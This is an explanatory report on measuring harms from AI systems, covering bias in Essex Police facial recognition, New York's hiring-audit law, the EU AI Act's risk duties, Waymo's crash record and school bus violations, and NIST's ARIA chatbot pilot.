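Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also produces more false alerts, and many of the extra false alerts are for Black women. At a threshold of 50, Black women account for about 16 of the 21 false alerts. White women had no false alerts at any threshold in the table.

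The Cambridge study suggested a threshold below 55, and the force says that lowering it could reduce the bias in correct identifications. The laboratory's data only partly support this. The gap between recognition rates for Black and white men shrinks from about 8 percentage points at a threshold of 55 to 4.5 at 40, but for men and women combined, the gap is 3.2 points at both thresholds. Lowering the threshold to treat suspects more equally might therefore achieve little, while increasing the disparity among innocent people.

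The laboratory considers the software "equitable" at 55 because it found no significant difference between groups at that level. But only three people produced false alerts, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. A more informative criterion is whether the false alert rate for the worst-affected group stays below 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested by national police guidance. At 55 and with 2,000 faces on the watchlist, the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 11,000, well within the limit, although all the false alerts behind that estimate came from one volunteer.

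### The pause and the return to 55

Essex Police last used the system before the pause on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published an audit.

Accounts differ on why Essex Police paused live facial recognition. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts within nine days, but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study, which the force elsewhere gives as the reason. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes it to the regulator's audit. The audit can't be the whole explanation, because it took place in November, as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* points out. The false alerts and the Cambridge study may both have contributed.

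On its website, the force blames poor-quality watchlist images for all four false alerts it had recorded by then. Jennings's descriptions support this for the October 2024 alert and the first of the three August alerts. But the second August image was of "reasonable quality" and scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The third was a large file, but it showed a missing child from the side. It scored 75.46 against the wrong person, although none of the laboratory's volunteers had triggered a false alert above 61. A threshold high enough to prevent that alert would have made the system miss many more wanted people.

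During the pause, the force set minimum sizes for faces in watchlist photographs and raised the minimum for faces on camera. Corsight also changed its software to reduce the disparity in correct identifications. According to the ethics committee's minutes, Corsight made this change after both teams' analyses, so neither test can show whether it worked.

The force then asked Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, about the threshold. Taylor advised against going below 50 without exceptional need. Taylor also advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. If the threshold were lowered to 51, the system would find another 1.7% of wanted people but add 0.23% to the false alarms. Taylor thought this was not necessarily worth it.

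These two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. The 0.23% also matches the laboratory's results for 180,000 faces. For 2,000 faces, there would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 passers-by, or nearly one per deployment at the force's average of 34,000 faces. If the laboratory's recognition rate held, the force would recognise roughly one extra wanted person every 11 deployments. Taylor's caution is therefore reasonable on the laboratory's figures, but less clearly so on the force's own, because Essex had recorded only four false alerts where the laboratory's rate would predict about 50.

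The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch had called the episode a "fiasco". The group also pointed to the Cambridge study's finding that deployments had no noticeable effect on crime.

### Zero false matches in 353,000 faces

Corsight announced later in 2026 that the system had scanned 353,000 faces since its return without a false match. There had been 22 deployments, 173 alerts and 57 arrests. By the rule of three, the underlying false alert rate could still be as high as 3 in 353,000, or about 1 in 118,000, which is far below the guidance limit of 1 in 1,000.

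This result is also better than the laboratory's test would predict. At the laboratory's rate of one false alert in 51,000 faces, Essex would have been expected to have about seven false alerts, and the chance of having none would be roughly 0.1%. The new image settings may have helped. The laboratory's watchlist was also one third Black and one third Asian, which may have produced more false matches among its volunteers than a typical Essex list would among local people.

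The count is uncertain, however. Officers intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts, so they presumably judged the other 30 matches by eye and could have been mistaken. On its website, the force also lists 16 deployments, probably among the 22, with no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention", without explaining what happened. If officers stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, the harm the force had feared occurred even though the software made no mistake.

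A clean result for everyone is also much weaker evidence about a small group. If one in 20 of the faces belonged to a Black person, the rule of three would be based on 17,650 faces, and the rate for Black people could be as high as 1 in 5,900. The force does not know how many of the faces belonged to Black people, because it deletes the data of people who don't match.

The denominator also affects the comparison with older results. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported on a study of trials by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, in which only eight of 42 matches were correct. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported one false alert in 383,356 match attempts in Essex, so 99.9997% of attempts produced no false alert. The London figure is a share of alerts, while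 the Essex figure is a share of all match attempts, and a system that never raised an alert would score 100% on the Essex measure.

An officer deciding whether to approach somebody needs to know what share of alerts is wrong. In Essex, about 1% of alerts were wrong before the pause. After use resumed, none of the 143 interventions reportedly followed a false match, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 2%.

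### London and the national database

The Metropolitan Police now report far fewer false alerts than in the 2019 study. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people who passed fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The 95% confidence interval for the false alert rate extends up to about 1 in 84,000, so the true rate could be the same as in Essex. One false alert is too few to show whether errors fall evenly across ethnic groups.

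The problem is more serious in searches of the Police National Database, where police compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with stored custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office identified bias in the software used for these searches, which is separate from the software in the Essex vans. The Information Commissioner's Office was examining the problem in March 2026, according to Biometric Update.

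The database holds millions of photographs, so each search has many more chances of a false match than a search of a van's watchlist. If the laboratory's rate of 0.17% for 180,000 faces rose in proportion to the number of faces, it would be about 9% for ten million. Other software would give a different number, but a good result with 2,000 faces doesn't show that false matches would be rare in searches of the database.

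A false match can also do more harm there, because the person isn't in front of an officer who can check their identity straight away. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Face-searching software had confused him with another person of south Asian heritage.

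## Hiring audits in New York and the duty to foresee harm in EU law

British law required Essex Police to make reasonable enquiries about discrimination but left the force to decide what to measure. New York City gives employers much less choice about what to measure in hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, treats unequal selection as the harm and sets out which groups to compare and a single formula for comparing them. The European Union's AI Act also covers hiring software, but it requires the companies that build such systems, and some of the organisations that use them, to work out for themselves what harm the systems could do.

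### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions and substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the main duties. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

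The audit compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, for example to an interview. The metric is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group*

If a tool advances 250 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20/25, or 0.80. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss an important disparity, because two groups may be equally likely to beat the median even though one is almost absent from the top 5% whom the employer interviews.

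The auditor calculates ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. In an invented example with 1,000 applicants in each group, a tool selects 18% of Black women, 26% of Black men, 26% of white women and 22% of white men. The ratio is 0.92 for women and 0.92 for Black applicants, but 0.69 for Black women.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors often mention the 80% threshold from American discrimination law, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has still met this law's audit requirement. It may face a claim under another law. Like statistical parity in the Amsterdam case, the formula ignores qualifications, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate a tool but doesn't prove that it is unfair. A high ratio proves little about quality, since a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00.

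### Real applicants and small groups

Auditors normally use historical data, which are records of what happened when employers used the tool on real candidates. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as covering "the actual population of job seekers". Using these records avoids the problem in the Thai eye study, which left out unclear photographs. But a new tool has no such records, so the city accepts test data when there are too few.

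An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, but only if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide one employer's results. If ten employers of equal size each select 25% of men, and nine select 25% of women while the tenth selects 12.5%, the pooled ratio for women is 0.95. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.50.

New York City's rules let an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason, the group's number of applicants and its selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. The exclusion makes sense for groups too small to give a stable ratio, but stability depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. Among 50,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 950, even though that is enough people to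 estimate the group's selection rate to within about three percentage points.

Among 500 applicants, the auditor must include a group of ten. Suppose the highest selection rate among the other groups is 25%. If the tool selects two of the ten, their rate is 20%. If it selects three, their rate is 30%, which becomes the highest. That one extra selection lowers the ratio of another group's 22% rate to the highest rate from 0.88 to 0.73.

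### Age and disability

The audit does not cover age or disability, although city employers may not discriminate on either ground. If a tool selects 25% of applicants under 40 and 10% of older ones, the age ratio is 0.40, but the employer can publish a clean audit without anyone calculating that ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, avoids the official term "bias audit" partly because the audits cover only race and gender. An older applicant who reads that a tool has passed a "bias audit" could easily assume that the auditor checked for age bias.

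The formula would work for age with little change if employers collected applicants' ages. Disability is harder to fit because many applicants will not disclose one and disabilities differ so much. Software that scores video interviews might mark down a person with a stammer but not a wheelchair user. One ratio for all disabled applicants would average these two results, so watching people with particular disabilities use the tool would reveal more.

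The notice requirement in New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the closest the law comes to addressing harm in advance. Employers must give candidates at least ten business days' notice and let them request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the city's rules do not oblige employers to provide an alternative process. Candidates also have to guess, before they have seen the tool, that it will treat them badly.

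### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many employers use a tool covered by the law. An employer can decide that its tool is exempt, for instance because recruiters give the score no more weight than any other factor. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

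Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to New York City's law by avoiding AI hiring software, even though the city was not enforcing the law. A count of published audits does not show this effect, whether or not it was good for applicants.

Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.80, but the published audits may not be typical. An employer that gets a poor result has good reason to drop the tool or to conclude that the law doesn't apply, so the ratios are weak evidence about tools whose audits weren't published.

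In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The failings included inconsistent handling of complaints, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of employers' bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The state's auditors also rechecked 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

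The 17 possible violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. But even if half turned out to be lawful, the city would have missed most of the rest. These failures came from the law's vague scope and from officials who seldom checked compliance, not from the impact ratio, which anyone with the numbers can calculate. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

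### What the AI Act asks companies to foresee

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, welfare decisions and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The current text of *Article 9*, published by the European Commission, requires a provider to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. The provider of a hiring tool might foresee that the software will mark down applicants with career gaps, which would harm parents and people who have been ill. New York does not require audits to measure this effect. Under Article 9,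 the provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups, which the article does not name.

Providers must test their systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". They choose these metrics in advance, and the metrics must suit the system's purpose but need not measure each harm the provider foresaw. For example, a provider could require its tool to agree with experienced recruiters 90% of the time, and the tool might pass because it had learned the recruiters' prejudices. The Act separately requires providers to examine their data for bias, but it prescribes no equivalent of the impact ratio.

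The duty also works only as well as the provider can foresee harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Their subject is general-purpose AI, which has many more possible uses than a hiring tool, so the problem may be smaller here. EN 18228, a new standard described in VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), will also help by turning Article 9 into a structured process, but a provider can follow every step and still not think of older applicants.

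### The deployer's assessment and tests on real people

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, if the system falls under Annex III. They must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those groups risk and what they will do if the harms occur. This comes closer than Article 9 to naming harms for particular groups.

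According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems must carry out the assessment. A city hall that screens job applicants with AI would have to name the affected groups, while a supermarket chain with the same software usually would not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that member states may demand more of public bodies.

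Amsterdam would have had to make such a list for its welfare fraud model if the duty had applied at the time. Making the list might have led somebody to ask about parents, but the Act would not have required them to.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* covers tests in real conditions before release. It permits them but does not require them, and Article 9 likewise states only that testing "may include" them. The provider has to write a plan describing the test's aims, methods, place, period and population. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the authorities must approve the plan, though 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit decision. Participants must normally consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These safeguards protect the people in the test. The definition of the plan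 doesn't mention the harms foreseen under Article 9, so a provider could run an approved field test that measured only speed and accuracy.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must be able to use this data to judge whether the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements, including Article 9. Article 9 requires the provider to use monitoring data to look for further risks, so a harm that nobody foresaw can be added to the list once monitoring reveals it.

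The connection in the other direction, from foreseen harms to monitoring, is much weaker. Article 72 does not require a metric, a group and a denominator for each foreseen harm, so it supports two readings. On the stricter reading, a provider must measure the harms it foresaw to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider could also read it more loosely and only track overall accuracy and confirm that its list of risks is up to date.

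NIST's voluntary framework is clearer. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, quote its instruction to choose measurements for the risks already listed, starting with the most significant. Under the framework, organisations should also document the risks they will not or cannot measure. If a European provider had to do the same, a regulator could ask why career gaps were listed as a risk but not monitored.

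The provider may also lack information about harm, because it may know only the scores, while the employer knows whom it rejected. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it exempts sensitive operational data held by police. It also does not require the provider to monitor the harms that a deployer has named under Article 27.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first informing the authorities.

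The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers events that a system causes "directly or indirectly". It includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring can qualify. But reporting works best for events that somebody notices, such as a death. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, and cannot tell whether the tool rejects people over 50 twice as often as younger applicants. Unless the provider or employer compares rejection rates by age, neither may discover an incident to report.

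### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed many of them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, the general starting date did not move. The dates for systems in Annex III, such as hiring tools, are now:

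| Article | Who acts | What the article covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | Provider | Foreseeing, testing and reducing risks | 2 December 2027 |
| **27** | Some deployers | Assessing effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
| **60** | Provider, by choice | Testing in real conditions | 2 August 2026 |
| **72** | Provider | Monitoring after release | 2 August 2026 |
| **73** | Provider | Reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

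For AI in regulated products, Article 9 applies from 2 August 2028.

Under Article 72, providers of hiring tools must spend 16 months monitoring compliance with requirements that do not yet bind them. The rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so a provider could argue that its tool does not yet count as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* nevertheless lists the monitoring and reporting duties as in force since August 2026 for AI in products.

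The Act also exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules start, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, the exemption covers a hiring tool that goes on sale to private employers today, so its provider might never have to monitor it.

### Fixed formulas or open duties

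The best argument for New York's approach is that outsiders can check the results. Audits of different tools use the same formulas for the same groups, and nobody can switch to a more flattering formula after seeing the data. The comptroller's staff could review 32 companies because the law specifies what each must publish. Under the AI Act, rival providers of hiring tools may choose different metrics, and most of their documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

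The argument for open duties is that legislators also overlook harms. New York would have to change its law before auditors had to count older applicants, whereas the AI Act already requires a provider to consider them if the risk to them is foreseeable. An open duty can also cover a harm specific to one product, such as a video tool misreading a stammer. No legislator could list in advance all the relevant groups and formulas for a general-purpose chatbot.

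No one has yet shown that either law reduces discrimination in hiring. The AI Act's main duties haven't taken effect, and too few employers have published ratios under New York's law to show a trend.

A law could combine the two approaches by requiring every employer to publish impact ratios for a short list of groups, including age groups, and requiring the provider to add the harms it foresees, each with its own metric and denominator. The EU could move in this direction when the Commission publishes its guidance and template for monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027. The template could include a row for every foreseen harm. But the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to make a template binding, so a provider could leave those rows out.

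## Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Someone rejected by hiring software may never find out why, but a car crash is harder to miss. Miles driven are also easy to count, and human drivers on the same streets provide a baseline. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a detailed comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the crash figures did not show that some of the same cars had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off.

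### From hazards to scenarios

In its safety report, Waymo (2020) describes several methods for finding hazards before release, including a form of failure mode and effects analysis. Another, fault tree analysis, starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works back to the failures that could cause it. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe actions that can occur even when every part is working, such as setting off at the wrong moment.

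Engineers turn the hazards into safety requirements, which they test in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. The test scenarios cover basic driving skills and common crash situations. In an invented example, the hazard is a child running out from behind a parked van. The requirement is to slow down near parked vans, and the simulation varies the child's speed and the car's distance.

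After release, Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, including those at intersections and those with cyclists. The types used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) come from existing databases of human crashes, which makes it possible to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The types don't cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash.

### 271 million miles

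Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The cars drove 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company's published figures imply roughly these totals, which include crashes that were someone else's fault:

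| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| **An airbag in any vehicle** | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| **Any reported injury** | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| **An injured pedestrian** | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| **An injured cyclist** | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| **An injured motorcyclist** | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

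The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's own crashes but no uncertainty in the human figures. The reduction is large even at the low end of each interval.

The difference between Waymo and human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with the 169 that human drivers would have had.

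Some local results are weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none by chance about 15% of the time. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

### Building the human baseline

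The baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo uses data from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers. A crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver usually adds only one to Waymo's. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the company look almost twice as bad as it should.

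The most debatable step is the correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the correction counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. The estimate is national, and under-reporting may differ between cities. But without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

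In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and excluded about a quarter, including those on private property. For the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors. Only 22% of the incidents possibly met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, probably largely because other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, while Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

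The study is good independent support, although it covers older driving and its judgements are subjective. It also relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and other operators release little or nothing, so outsiders can't check whether their cars are as safe as Waymo's.

A harder question is which human drivers to compare with. Waymo's baseline includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, which is suitable for testing whether the cars improve on today's driving. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, sets a higher standard in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that a driverless car should match a careful and competent driver in every specific situation, so a good average would not excuse handling one clear-cut situation badly. He also objects that Waymo drove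 most of its miles on older software, whose results may not predict how the current version behaves.

### Nineteen violations in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Georgia's school buses use similar signals. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a Waymo in Atlanta that stopped for a bus displaying them on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. It thought there had probably been earlier incidents, given how far Waymo's cars had driven.

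The Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its own bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. The district, Austin ISD, described its findings in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). By 20 November it had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

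Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, disputing the district's assessment of the risk.

### The recall

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. The company had already changed the software, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature in its cars made them avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. This software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

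Waymo's monitoring had picked up one such event on 22 September. In October its engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed buses with their stop arms out. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, so some of Austin's five later violations may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault but no collisions.

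The filing does not explain everything in the district's videos. Koopman points out that many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed, so they can't have stopped and then started again. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. Waymo may have correctly explained one fault while others remained.

### After the fix

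By mid-January 2026 the count of violations in Austin had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News. Five more in eight weeks is a lower rate than before, but those weeks included the winter holidays, and the counts are too small to show that the fix helped.

On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin failed in another way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how the car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

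Eleven days later, a Waymo struck a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries. The federal government is investigating that collision separately. When The Texas Tribune (2026) covered the school bus problem in March, no Waymo had hit a child while passing a school bus, though an assistant chief of the district's police feared it could be a matter of time.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The violations continued but did not necessarily become more frequent, because the fleet drove many more miles after the fix than in the few months before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents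 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public.

Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

### What the crash rate leaves out

A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone lowers the crash rate, because it adds miles but no crashes. None of the 24 violations in Austin therefore worsened Waymo's crash record. Even if a car had hit a child, the number of crashes with injured pedestrians would have risen from 7 to 8, still 91% below the human baseline.

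Crashes are too rare to reveal a danger like this quickly. Suppose one illegal pass in 5,000 injures a child. At 1.5 passes a week, the first injury in the city would come after about 64 years, on average. The danger would still be real, especially if the same software were driving in a hundred cities.

Waymo's public figures had also moved further from everyday driving behaviour. In June 2025, the company refocused its safety website on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable for measuring injuries, and figures for minor crashes remained available to download. But when an Austin television station asked about the buses, Waymo responded partly by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, which did not answer the question.

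A better measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car passes illegally:

*violation rate = illegal passes ÷ encounters with a bus displaying its stop signals*

If Waymo's cars in Austin met 500 stopped school buses a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 0.3%. Dividing by miles instead would make the problem look tiny, because cars drive most of their miles nowhere near a school bus. Measuring violations per encounter would also give results quickly. Waymo told Education Week that its fleet has thousands of school bus encounters a week, and by the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

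NHTSA asked for this denominator a week before the recall. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's logs may undercount these encounters, since a car that fails to recognise a bus may not record the encounter. Cameras on the buses would provide an independent check. Evaluators should also separately report cases in which a child was in or near the road, because those are the most dangerous.

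### Do people do any better?

Waymo claims that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman disagrees, based on a rough comparison from Austin. The school district there had recorded 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymos, equivalent to 12% of the cars. It had issued more than 7,000 violations across all vehicles, which Koopman estimates at around 1% of the city's human drivers.

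But a robotaxi works for much of the day, while a private car is usually parked. If each Waymo met 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two would have about the same rate of violations per encounter. Neither side has published that rate for both people and Waymos, so it is not known which is higher.

Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of drivers with one violation did not receive a second that semester, and concludes that people learn from their fines. That may be true, but if only 1% of drivers get a violation, nearly all of those who do would avoid a second by luck. The stronger point is that a software fault in one Waymo is likely to be present in the whole fleet, while a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver.

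### Had Waymo foreseen the danger?

Waymo had considered school buses and knew that its cars had to stop for them. Its 2020 safety report mentions school buses among the things its cameras help identify, and the recall filing describes cars that were already yielding to a bus when the fault made them drive on.

It is less clear whether the company tested the August 2025 software for *staying* stopped. The recall filing does not describe the tests that this release passed. Perhaps the list of scenarios had a gap, and no test required a car to wait until the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. Or there may have been such a test, but it did not resemble the street closely enough because it lacked the traffic that led the new software to classify the car as blocking the bus. NHTSA's December request also asked for every relevant test, simulation and metric, and the answers could settle the matter.

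By November, the danger had been named and engineers had what the filing calls "successful validation" of the software fix. Violations continued, so the validation missed at least some of the situations that cars met on the road. Waymo later worked with the Austin district to collect data on buses' light patterns in different conditions, which suggests that its earlier data had gaps. The remote worker's mistake in January also created the same danger, and changing the car's software alone might not have prevented it.

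Waymo can fairly say that its monitoring found the original fault and that its engineers fixed it within weeks. Its decision to keep driving during school bus hours after violations continued is harder to defend. The company could have paused driverless service in Austin during those hours until cars with safety drivers had encountered enough stopped buses without a violation to show that the fix worked.

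## The US government's pilot of field tests for chatbots

Conversations with chatbots have no equivalent of the police records that provide a baseline for car crashes. In 2024 NIST began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in which recruited people test chatbots. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot gathered far more detail about each chatbot than a standard benchmark does, but its published scores give little information about the harms it was designed around.

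### Television spoilers instead of secrets

NIST did not want to test chatbots with real personal data or dangerous instructions. It wrote three harmless scenarios, each standing in for a graver risk:

| Scenario | What the application had to do | Graver risk |
|---|---|---|
| **TV Spoilers** | Discuss a series without revealing later events | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
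| **Meal Planner** | Suggest food that suits the user's diet and preferences | Faulty personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| **Pathfinder** | Plan a trip using true information | Confident false statements |

An application could break its rules, or "guardrails", by releasing information it should withhold or by not giving users information they should get, so a TV guide that refused every question would also fail.

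In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) defend such stand-ins by citing NIST's long experience with them. Since 1996, for example, NIST has tested voice recognition on recorded telephone conversations instead of in banks and call centres. But the software in those tests still has to recognise a voice, whereas the spoiler scenario changes the information the chatbot must protect. Schwartz and colleagues accept that NIST still has to establish how well the scenarios approximate the real risks.

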